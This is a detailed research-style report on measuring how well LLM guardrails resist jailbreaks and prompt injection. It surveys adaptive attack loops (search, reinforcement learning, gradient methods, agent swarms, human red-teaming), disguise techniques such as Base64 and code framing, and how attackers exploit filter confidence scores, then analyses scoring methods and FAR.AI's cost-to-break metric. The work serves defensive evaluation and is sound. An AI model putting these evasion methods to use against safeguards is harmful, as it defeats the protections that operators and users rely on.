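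Part of that agreement may arise because some guardrails flag more of everything, harmful or not. GradientCuff had the highest detection rate on conversations, but it wrongly flagged 8.3% of one set of ordinary prompts, more than any other guardrail. The direct version of SelfDefend, which came second on conversations, wrongly flagged 22.1% of a set of harmless prompts written to look suspicious. Comparing the guardrails at equal false-positive rates could change their ranking considerably.

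Single-prompt results are a much weaker guide to the actual detection rate in conversations. WildGuard and the intent version of SelfDefend flagged nearly 80% of single-turn attacks, but only 13% of multi-turn ones on average. A buyer can reasonably reject a guardrail because of a poor single-prompt result, but a good result is not enough to approve it for a chat assistant.

Testing with conversations can't replace testing with single prompts either. The three Nova models were much more vulnerable to Cisco's single prompts than to its conversations, and AutoDAN-Turbo did better than Crescendo on two of the three models that He and colleagues tested. Among guardrails, WildGuard's input check flagged 24.3% of the ActorAttack scripts but only 20.3% of the single prompts in Bengali. A test with only English conversations would have missed that weakness.

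## What happens when the attacker adapts to the guardrail

A guardrail's score on saved prompts doesn't show how it would fare against someone trying to beat it specifically. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

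### Twelve defences and one loop

The defences fall into four groups:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add instructions or markers to the prompt.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the target model.
- Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are guardrails.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

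Every attack repeats a loop in which the attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them against the defended system, selects the most promising, and uses the results to propose better ones. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model on the scores, while search attacks have a language model rewrite the best candidates so far. Human red-teamers run the loop by hand.

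Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for fixed attacks, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

The tests of the four filters used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks with tools such as email. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the data an agent reads to make it do something its user didn't ask for. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target model. The fixed attack is a standard AgentDojo template.

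| Filter | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, so a static test would have given it a perfect score. It also resisted the search attack best, but with PIGuard in place the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a filter. Some of PIGuard's resistance may come from blocking too much in general.

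Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures may not be comparable across defences, because they followed each developer's own test procedure. The filters shared a benchmark, but they left out some attack tasks for Protect AI because the filter made them impossible. Results also depend on the target model. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed template never worked, even without a filter, while the search attack succeeded 75% of the time without a filter and 49% with PIGuard.

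A later comparison found a smaller gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks raised the average success rate across the defences from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and by 11.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B. The gap may be smaller partly because this comparison started from the best of several fixed attacks instead of a single template.

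### What the attacker could see

In the filter tests, the search attack received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. The score is a considerable advantage because it lets the attacker see that a change helped, for example by lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.7, even when the filter still blocks the text. Someone attacking a finished product may see only a refusal.

The attacker also had up to 800 queries per scenario, although most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200. Nasr and colleagues defend these generous terms as normal practice in computer security, where testers assume the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Their tests are better evidence of whether a defence can be broken than of how much effort an ordinary attacker would need.

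With Llama-3.3-70B as the target, the search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge.

However, hiding the confidence score does not reliably protect a guardrail. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* describes an automated attack that evaded the strongest filters in commercial use using only whether each attempt was flagged.

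Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search attack succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

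### From prompt injection to jailbreaks

These results don't directly measure how well guardrails stop jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues tested the four filters only against prompt injection, and the two defences they tested against jailbreaks, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are not filters.

A prompt injection may be a request for something as ordinary as sending an email. It is an attack only because the instruction came from the wrong person, which a filter may be unable to detect from the text. A jailbreak is meant to produce harmful content, so a filter has more to detect, especially if it also checks the response. The 90% success rates against filters may therefore overstate how often jailbreaks would succeed.

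*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that adaptive jailbreaks can beat guardrails. Its attacker keeps a pool of ways to disguise a request. When the guardrail blocks one disguise, the attacker chooses another and adds it to the prompt. The attacker succeeded almost 100% of the time against YuFeng-XGuard, a recent guardrail. Success means only that the guardrail passed a prompt that still had its harmful intent.

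Results vary between guardrails and attackers. Llama Guard did little to stop TAP, as described earlier, but Zhang and colleagues report that their guardrail, SelfGrader, remained robust under adaptive jailbreaks. They have an interest in that result, so an attack by someone else would be a stronger test.

### When fixed prompts are too familiar

A static score can be misleading even if nobody adapts to the guardrail, because guardrail developers train on known attacks and public benchmarks contain many of the same attacks or close variants.

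*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Accuracy also counts harmless prompts that the guardrail correctly allowed, but Young's totals imply a similar drop for harmful prompts alone, from about 90% caught in the public set to between 29% and 36% in the new one.

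Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop may have happened because its developers trained it on the public prompts, but Young acknowledges that the study can't prove this. The new prompts also differ from the public ones. Many present a request as business or research, and one asks about the process for getting access to a company's vendor database, which a guardrail without any context could reasonably allow. The authors wrote the new prompts themselves, and with only 145 of them, the margin of error is about 8 points, which is far too small to explain the drop.

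Young suggests that guardrails with a smaller drop may be better choices against new attacks. The two smallest drops were 6.5 points for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and 9.9 points for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-1B, but both models handled only about 65% of harmless prompts correctly. Since 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful, a guardrail that flagged everything would score 93% on them. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, unless its false-positive rate is also low.

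Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, avoided the problem of comparing different requests. They gave an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, then disguised the same prompts in three ways that they considered unfamiliar to it:

| Form of the prompt | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Plain wording | 72% |
| SmartGPT, a template | 50% |
| CodeChameleon, a programming task | 20% |
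| Base64, an encoding | 12% |

None of these attacks adapted to Llama Guard. The requests stayed the same, so the disguises must account for the drop.

Yang and colleagues then built a guardrail that detects unfamiliar prompts and trains on them. It reached its best detection rate on a new attack after a median of two updates, so operators can repair a weakness quickly once they know about it. For the same reason, a high score on a static test may show only that the developer has already trained on the attacks in it.

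### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that a guardrail has a weakness, but a guardrail that withstands one attack may still fail against a different attacker or a larger budget. Researchers studying image classifiers learned this when simple new attacks repeatedly broke published defences.

The difference can be stated exactly. Let 𝒜 be the set of all attackers with a given level of access and a given budget. The guardrail's true robustness R is the share of objectives on which no attacker in 𝒜 would succeed. A tester can try only some of them, a subset T, and measures R_T, the share of objectives on which no attacker in T succeeded. Then

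R_T ≥ R

because every objective that beats the attackers in 𝒜 also beats those in T. Trying another attacker can lower R_T or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. An adaptive test therefore gives an upper limit on robustness. If one attacker succeeds on 20 of 100 objectives and a second succeeds on 15, including 10 of the same ones, the limit is 75%.

This holds only if the recorded successes are real. A judge that counts failed attacks as successes could push the measured figure below the true one, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. Sampling error also matters if the tester wants to generalise beyond the objectives in the test.

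The limit also requires counting objectives rather than attempts. In the human competition, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a filter and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. PromptGuard is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. The participants in the two challenges probably differed or practiced different amounts, which affects the success rate per submission.

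In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) show how much the result can depend on the attacker. Their attack uses up to 16 AI agents that share notes while looking for a prompt injection that works. They tried different models as the attacker on the same 100 scenarios. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt. The attacker was allowed 150 queries in the first four columns of results and 320 in the last.

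| Target model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |

A tester who used only the three Flash models as attackers would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. With a stronger attacker and about twice as many queries, Argon failed in a third of the scenarios. These tests used models without separate filters, and the attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task. They provide little evidence about any particular guardrail, but guardrail test results depend on the attacker in the same way.

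### When the attacker refuses to attack

Attackers can also fail for reasons unrelated to the target. Many automated attackers are language models trained to refuse harmful requests, including requests to write jailbreaks. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) found in *ADVERSA* that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. If an attacker refused 85% of objectives and succeeded on 60% of the rest, its overall success rate would be 9%.

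Owiredu-Ashley therefore trained a version of Llama 3.1 to attack without refusing, then ran it against three models on five objectives each. The attacker still refused three times, all in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini received nothing on those turns, but they still counted towards the ten-turn limit for each conversation.

The attacker succeeded in one of five conversations with Gemini, one of five with GPT-5.2 and two of five with Claude Opus 4.6. The attacker's refusals affected Gemini's result, but probably only slightly. The paper says these refusals lost three of ten possible turns, but its averages imply about 41 turns across Gemini's five conversations. With only five conversations per model, one more success would change the ranking anyway.

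Another problem was that in early trials with up to 30 turns, the attacker tended to abandon its objective after about 15 turns and start thanking the target for its insights. A tester who counted those later turns as resisted attacks would overstate the target's robustness, because the attacker had stopped attacking.

Testers can log the attacker's refusals and check whether its messages still pursue the objective. They can also run the attacker against an unprotected model first. If it rarely succeeds there, its failure against a guardrail is little evidence that the guardrail works.

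### Defences that held, and for how long

The best-documented case of a jailbreak filter withstanding a serious test comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that reads the target model's internal signals and sends suspicious exchanges to a second classifier. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over about 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. No attack worked on all eight. The filter achieved this while flagging only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

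An older version had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the red-teamers would have expected to find 3.7 in the new system. If discoveries were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The new filter is probably better, but the count is not strong evidence by itself.

A guardrail that withstands one group of attackers may also fail against the next. For an intermediate version of the system, participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no attack that worked on all the questions. Experts outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking against the newest filter Anthropic had deployed, using 25 harmful biology prompts. Between 92% and 100% of the prompts got past it, depending on the target model. The red-teamers'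 results accurately described what they had managed, but the upper limit they gave for robustness was much too high for this attacker.

Some defences against prompt injection have held up because they don't need to recognise malicious text. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. The only one that leaked no secrets, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary application code to check each response before the user received it. Such a check is much easier when the developer knows exactly which secrets must not appear. Harmful advice can take countless forms, so the result probably doesn't apply to jailbreaks.

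*AutoDojo* (2026) likewise found that CaMeL and ROPE, which restrict the sources an agent may use for the details of an action, resisted attacks best. For example, a system could refuse to send email to an address that came from an untrusted document. Nasr and colleagues left defences like CaMeL out of their search tests because the defences' design would make the attacks fail in most scenarios. They also note that these defences suit a limited range of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.

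Success rates at several query budgets are more informative than a single low rate. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests a defence that checks whether outside content caused an agent's action. When the attacker's budget rose from 200 to 500 queries, attacks succeeded more often against earlier defences but not against AttriGuard. *WARD* (2026) also reports that more tries helped attackers against existing guardrails, while its own guardrail became harder to beat with each round of training on new attacks. If the success rate stays flat as the budget grows, that is good evidence that more of the same attack won't help, but a different attack might still work.

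### What the average of the two scores means

A static score estimates how often a guardrail detects a particular kind of fixed prompt. Adding more prompts of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. An adaptive score is an upper limit on robustness, so further testing can lower it but not raise it.

Suppose a guardrail detects 95% of fixed prompts, and an adaptive attacker fails on 30% of objectives. The average, 62.5%, badly underestimates detection of fixed prompts and greatly overstates robustness, since the attacker has already succeeded on 70% of objectives. It is still an upper limit on robustness, but a looser one than the 30% the tester already had.

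Weaker testing also raises the average. If a less capable attacker had failed on 80% of the objectives, the same guardrail would have scored 87.5%. A vendor that tests with a stronger attacker or a larger budget can therefore score lower than a competitor with a worse guardrail but an easier test.

Averaging scores across several adaptive attackers has the same flaw. Gemini 4 Argon resisted three attackers in every scenario and the fourth in 87%, for an average of 96.8%. The three weaker attackers exposed no failures that the strongest one had missed, but including them raises the score by almost 10 points.

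Static tests are still useful to a buyer, because many real attackers copy prompts they find online. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that filters are useful because they can stop unsophisticated attacks, even if a determined attacker gets through. But a report should give the static and adaptive results separately, and list the attacker, its access and its budget beside the adaptive one. A reader learns little from "Resisted 87%" without knowing that the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon with 150 queries.

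## The minimum and other alternatives to the average

A tester with results for several attack methods can report a worst case instead of an average. There are two ways to do this, and they can give very different figures:

- The per-method minimum is the detection rate on the attack method against which the guardrail does worst.
- The per-objective worst case is the share of objectives for which every attack method tried has failed.

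Suppose a tester runs three methods on ten objectives. The first method succeeds on objectives 1 to 3, the second on 4 to 6 and the third on 7 to 9. The guardrail stops each method on seven of the ten objectives, so the per-method minimum is 70%. But it stops all three methods only on objective 10, so the per-objective worst case is 10%.

To write this as formulas, let z_kj be 1 if the guardrail stopped method k on objective j, and 0 if it didn't. With J objectives:

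per-method minimum = min over k of (1/J) Σ_j z_kj

per-objective worst case = (1/J) Σ_j (min over k of z_kj)

The two measures differ only in the order of the steps. For the first, the tester averages over objectives and then picks the lowest average. For the second, the tester picks the worst result on each objective and then averages those results.

The per-objective worst case is never higher than the per-method minimum. The two are equal when the strongest method succeeds on every objective that any other method succeeds on. If all three methods in the example had succeeded on objectives 1 to 3, both measures would be 70%.

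The per-objective worst case therefore can't be calculated from a table of detection rates by method. If d_k is the detection rate on method k, the worst case can be anywhere from 1 − Σ(1 − d_k) to the lowest d_k, which is 10% to 70% in the example. To make the calculation possible, the tester has to run every method on the same objectives and publish the results for each objective. A benchmark assembled from unrelated datasets can only provide the per-method minimum.

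Combining many attackers can greatly lower the per-objective worst case. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search attack failed on 31% of a selected set of scenarios, but the human red-teamers collectively succeeded on every scenario in the set, so the worst case over all attackers was zero.

### Where the per-objective measure comes from

Researchers developed the per-objective measure while studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer. A typical one is an image changed so slightly that a person would still label it correctly. Each image in such a test corresponds to an objective.

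Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, criticised the usual practice of listing a classifier's error rate under each attack. Adding a column for the highest error rate was an improvement, but it could still greatly understate the danger. If each of 100 attacks fools the classifier on a different one of 100 images, every attack has an error rate of 1%, yet an attacker who can choose among them succeeds on every image. Goodfellow proposed "attack bundling", which keeps the most successful attack on each image before calculating the error rate.

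Bundling assumes that the attacker can try several attacks on the same target and see which one works. Goodfellow pointed out that the attacker may not have time, or the service may ban accounts that do this. Both limits could apply to a guardrail. If an operator suspends users after a few blocked prompts, the per-objective worst case describes a more persistent attacker than the operator will usually face.

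DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, ranked defences by their average result. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, objected that security requires a worst-case analysis. On one dataset, DEEPSEC had given its highest average score to a defence that other researchers had found weaker than an established alternative. Averaging was only one of several problems with DEEPSEC, which had also generated its attacks against undefended models and replayed them against the defended ones.

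In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommended reporting attack success by taking the best attack on each example before averaging. They argued that this makes defences easier to compare because it avoids conclusions such as "A is better against attack X and B is better against attack Y". They noted that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result.

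AutoAttack made evaluations of this kind routine. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a combination of four attacks with fixed settings. Three use the classifier's internal calculations to find a change that makes it mislabel the image, and the fourth tries random changes and checks the classifier's output scores. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

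On one defended classifier, 69.6%, 29.7%, 29.1% and 66.8% of images withstood the four attacks, respectively. The average is 48.8% and the lowest rate is 29.1%, but only 26.9% of images withstood all four. On another classifier, the rates were 89.5%, 0%, 0% and 35.8%. The average is 31.3%, even though two of the attacks succeeded on every image.

Most of the improvement came from replacing the average with the minimum. Across the 46 classifiers in Croce and Hein's main results, the lowest single rate and the combined rate differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The gap may be larger for language models, because jailbreak methods differ more than these four attacks do. For example, a role play, a Base64 encoding and a ten-turn conversation could each succeed on different objectives.

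*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, with more than 120 evaluations. Each attack in AutoAttack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. This saves computing time without changing the combined result, but the tester doesn't learn how the later attacks would have done on the full set. To get the per-method minimum as well, the tester has to run every attack on every image.

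Guardrail leaderboards could copy two features of *RobustBench*. A separate column gives the lowest result from AutoAttack or any outside evaluation, so a new attack can correct an old score. The software also flags models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. For natural image corruptions, *RobustBench* uses an average instead, because nobody chooses the corruption to fool the classifier.

The leaderboard is still the most widely used standardized benchmark of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). But *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) criticises fixed sets of attacks like AutoAttack because they don't show how close they come to the true worst case. Any worst case over a list of jailbreaks has the same limitation, because it covers only the methods on the list.

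The minimum score across attack methods may leave out combinations of those methods. For example, a guardrail could stop every role play and every encoded request but miss an encoded role play. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience against adversarial examples, defines the average and the worst case over attacks, and a third measure for an attacker who applies several attacks to the same input.

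### Between the average and the minimum

Several measures give more weight to bad results than the ordinary average does, without ignoring all the others. For K detection rates d₁, …, d_K:

- Arithmetic mean: (d₁ + … + d_K) / K
- Geometric mean: (d₁ × … × d_K)^(1/K)
- Harmonic mean: K / (1/d₁ + … + 1/d_K)
- Mean of the worst fraction: the arithmetic mean of the lowest αK rates, where α is a share such as one half

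The table applies them to four methods with detection rates of 95%, 95%, 95% and 10%, and then to a larger test with the same single weakness.

| Measure | Three methods at 95%, one at 10% | 49 methods at 95%, one at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 73.8% | 93.3% |
| Geometric mean | 54.1% | 90.8% |
| Mean of the worst half | 52.5% | 91.6% |
| Harmonic mean | 30.4% | 81.2% |
| Minimum | 10% | 10% |

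With four methods, the harmonic mean makes the weakness obvious. With 50, it is above 80%, which a reader could easily mistake for a decent result. The harmonic mean cannot exceed K times the lowest rate, which limits it to 40% in the first column but doesn't limit it in the second.

The harmonic mean also penalizes a loss more when the rate is already low. If all four rates are 95% and one falls to 85%, the harmonic mean drops by less than 3 points. If one rate falls from 20% to 10% while the other three stay at 95%, it drops by almost 19 points. That makes sense if an attack method that nearly always works is much more dangerous than one that sometimes works, but using the harmonic mean requires making that judgement about risk.

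HiveTrace uses such means at each of the three levels of its leaderboard:

1. The score on a dataset is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of harmless items that the guardrail allows.
2. The score for a group of related datasets, such as jailbreak tests, is the harmonic mean of the dataset scores.
3. The final score is the geometric mean of the group scores.

HiveTrace's reason for the second step is that "easy sets cannot hide a poor result". This is true of small groups but not of large ones. If 19 datasets in a group score 95% and one scores 10%, the group score is 67%.

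The third step dilutes a weakness further. Suppose the four scores in the first column of the table belong to the jailbreak group, and three other groups score 95% each. The jailbreak group then scores 30.4%, and the guardrail's final score is 71.5%. Arithmetic means at both steps would have given 89.7%, so HiveTrace's method helps, but a buyer still couldn't tell from the final score that the guardrail had nearly failed one dataset.

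A low dataset score can also come from false alarms. A guardrail that detects every attack but flags 95% of harmless items scores 9.5%, about the same as one that flags no harmless items but misses 95% of attacks. HiveTrace plots the average false-positive rate against the average miss rate, which helps readers tell these two cases apart.

A leaderboard that uses the geometric or harmonic mean should explain how it handles a group score of zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and the harmonic mean requires dividing by it. HiveTrace's formula for the final score applies only to group scores above zero. Leaving out a group that scored zero would raise the final score.

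### Adding attacks to the test

The measures react differently when a tester adds attacks. The table starts with the same four methods.

| Change to the test | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 73.8% | 30.4% | 10% |
| Add six near-copies of an easy attack (95%) | 86.5% | 51.4% | 10% |
| Add a near-copy of the hard attack (10%) | 61.0% | 21.6% | 10% |
| Add a new attack with a detection rate of 50% | 69.0% | 33.0% | 10% |
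| Add a new attack with a detection rate of 5% | 60.0% | 15.1% | 5% |

Adding copies of an easily blocked attack raises both means, even though the guardrail hasn't changed. The minimum stays at 10%. Adding an attack can lower the minimum or the per-objective worst case, but can't raise either.

A vendor can therefore inflate an average by adding easy attacks, but can inflate a minimum only by leaving out hard ones. Leaving out hard attacks is easier to notice than adding easy ones if the tester publishes the list of attacks. Two minimums are comparable only if they cover the same attacks, because a guardrail tested with 50 methods will usually have a lower minimum than an equally good one tested with five.

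Padding the set with easy attacks can raise the mean of the worst fraction, because that fraction then includes more methods. The worst quarter of four methods is one method, with a detection rate of 10%. After four near-copies of an easy attack are added, the worst quarter is two methods, with detection rates of 10% and 95% and a mean of 52.5%. Averaging a fixed number of the worst methods avoids this.

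Adding near-copies of a method doesn't affect the minimum, but dividing a method into parts can. A guardrail that detects 60% of encoded prompts may detect 95% of those in Base64 and 25% of those in Morse code. If 60% was the minimum, reporting the two encodings separately lowers it to 25%. If a tester treated every prompt as its own method, a single miss would make the minimum zero.

The per-objective worst case doesn't have this problem. It depends on whether any attack achieves each objective, not on how the tester groups attacks into methods. Adding attacks can still lower the figure, but only if one achieves an objective that no other attack had achieved. Near-identical attacks rarely do, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues advise testers to choose attacks that really differ.

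### Sampling error

The lowest of several measured rates is usually too low, because the worst result is often due to chance. Suppose a guardrail has a true detection rate of 90% on each of ten methods, and a tester tries each method 50 times. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or about 4.2 points. The lowest of the ten results is on average about 1.5 standard errors below the true rate, so the expected minimum is about 83%. With 100 methods, it would be about 78%.

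This bias shrinks as the number of trials grows. With 500 trials per method, the expected minimum is about 88%. Two identical guardrails could therefore get scores five points apart because one vendor ran more trials. The average has no such bias, since random errors in either direction tend to cancel out.

The minimum can also be too high, because the test leaves out stronger attacks. These two errors are in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

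Sampling error hardly matters when a guardrail does far worse on one attack method than on the rest. GPT-5.2's detection rate on ASCII art in *BELLS-O* was 11.6%, and its next-lowest rate there was 88.8%. Sampling error couldn't plausibly explain that gap. The bias in the minimum matters most when a guardrail does about equally well on every method, which is also when the minimum adds the least information to the average.

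Confidence bounds are the simplest remedy. If the lowest of ten rates is 84% on 50 trials, an ordinary 95% interval runs from about 71% to 92%. But that interval is meant for a method chosen in advance, and the tester chose this one because its rate was the lowest. Widening the intervals so that all ten hold at once with 95% confidence gives a range of about 65% to 94%.

A minimum number of trials per method also helps. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* gives a formula for testing whether a rate is above a threshold τ when the true rate is τ + δ:

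n = ((z_α √(τ(1 − τ)) + z_β √((τ + δ)(1 − τ − δ))) / δ)²

Here z_α and z_β set the acceptable risks of the two kinds of error. If the test has a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a rate that is only at the threshold and an 80% chance of recognising one that is higher, telling 85% from 75% takes 103 trials, and telling 80% from 75% takes 441. Testing ten methods at the finer precision would take more than 4,000 trials, which is easy with saved prompts but hard with live conversations.

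The third remedy is to retest the method that scored worst on fresh items and report only the second result. In the example with ten equal methods, the first test gives about 83% and the second gives 90% on average. If the rate stays low, the weakness is real. The retest takes 50 extra trials instead of 500. The second result may slightly overestimate the true minimum, because the tester may have picked the wrong method, so it is safer to retest the lowest two or three.

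The per-objective worst case avoids choosing an unlucky method. It is a plain average over objectives, so an ordinary confidence interval applies. But it is very sensitive to a judge that counts failed attacks as successes, because each additional method adds another chance of that error. FAR.AI's judge has a false-positive rate of 2.3%. If ten methods all failed on every objective and the judge's errors were independent, it would still record a success on about 21% of objectives. Evaluators should check the recorded successes by hand before publishing a worst case.

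### Success at different budgets

A minimum depends on how much effort the attacker could make, so another option is to report results at several budgets. Let A(b) be the share of objectives that an attacker achieves with a budget of b or less. The budget can be queries, turns, computing power, money or working hours. A(b) never falls as b grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can always stop early.

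Two invented guardrails show why a single point on this curve can mislead:

| | 10 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail C | 5% of objectives achieved | 30% | 90% |
| Guardrail D | 25% | 30% | 35% |

C and D would score the same on a test with 100 queries, but C is better against casual users, and D is much better against anyone who keeps trying.

The idea also comes from research on images, where the budget is usually the size of the change the attacker may make. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used two such curves instead of an averaged score. Carlini and colleagues recommended extending the curve until the attack succeeds every time, partly as a check on the test. If success falls as the budget grows, or never reaches 100% with an unlimited budget, something is probably wrong with the attack. Carlini objected to DEEPSEC partly because its results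 showed an attacker doing worse when allowed larger changes.

Language models don't have an equally natural unit. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes the total amount of computation, because one query can take far more to prepare than another. It reports that attacks based on a model's internal calculations needed much more computation against larger models, but that size gave little protection against templates that take little computation. Attackers can also reduce the computation needed by developing an attack on a smaller model and then using it on a larger one. Within a single model, the computation needed varied by up to about five times between types of harm.

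A curve can be condensed into the budget an attacker needs to reach a given level of success, such as achieving half the objectives. A small required budget signals a weak defence even if the attack success rate at some fixed budget is low. However, the required budget depends on which attacks the tester knows, so a better attack can suddenly make it much smaller.

### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

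The *AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI published in July 2026, measures the cost to break a system as the dollars an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a subject area. The system stops such an attack on at most 25% of those requests, so finding one shows that the per-method minimum in that area is 25% or lower.

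FAR.AI started with 67 techniques, most adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. They include 23 ways to frame a request, 21 additions such as a persona, 17 transformations such as an encoding, and 6 fixed follow-up messages. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose.

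The 360 harmful requests cover five areas, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI used three stages for each model and area:

1. Try each combination on 8 requests, and keep it if it works on at least 4.
2. Try the survivors on 24 new requests, and keep those that work on at least 12.
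3. Try the remaining ones on all 72, and count those that work on at least 54 as universal.

The new requests in the second stage solve much of the sampling problem described above. An attack with a true success rate of 30% has a 19% chance of passing the first stage, so hundreds of mediocre attacks could pass it by luck. Only about 3% of those would pass the second stage, and almost none would pass the third.

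The table gives the results for the four main models. The price is FAR.AI's spending on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

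On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. But random and expert attacks tended to succeed in the same places. Across the ten combinations of Grok and Gemini with the five areas, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. A low-effort random search may therefore be enough to find where a system is weak, even if it underestimates how weak the system is there.

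An average price per jailbreak isn't quite what an attacker would pay, since one jailbreak is enough and many of those found are variations on the same idea. FAR.AI therefore also estimates the expected cost of finding the first one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor

The imagined attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and runs the full 103 only if it looks promising. The redundancy factor raises the cost when the successful attacks are very similar, because an attacker is less likely to find one particular idea than any one of ten different ideas. For example, at 2 cents per attempt, an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate, 100 candidates and a redundancy factor of 2, the cost is $70.

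| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

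The $14,200 is a statistical limit for cases in which FAR.AI found no working attack. It relies on the "rule of three": if none of n random attacks works, the true share of working attacks is below about 3/n (three in a thousand for 1,000 attacks), with 95% confidence. The limit is the same for Grok in biology as for Claude in every area, so it can't show which is harder to break.

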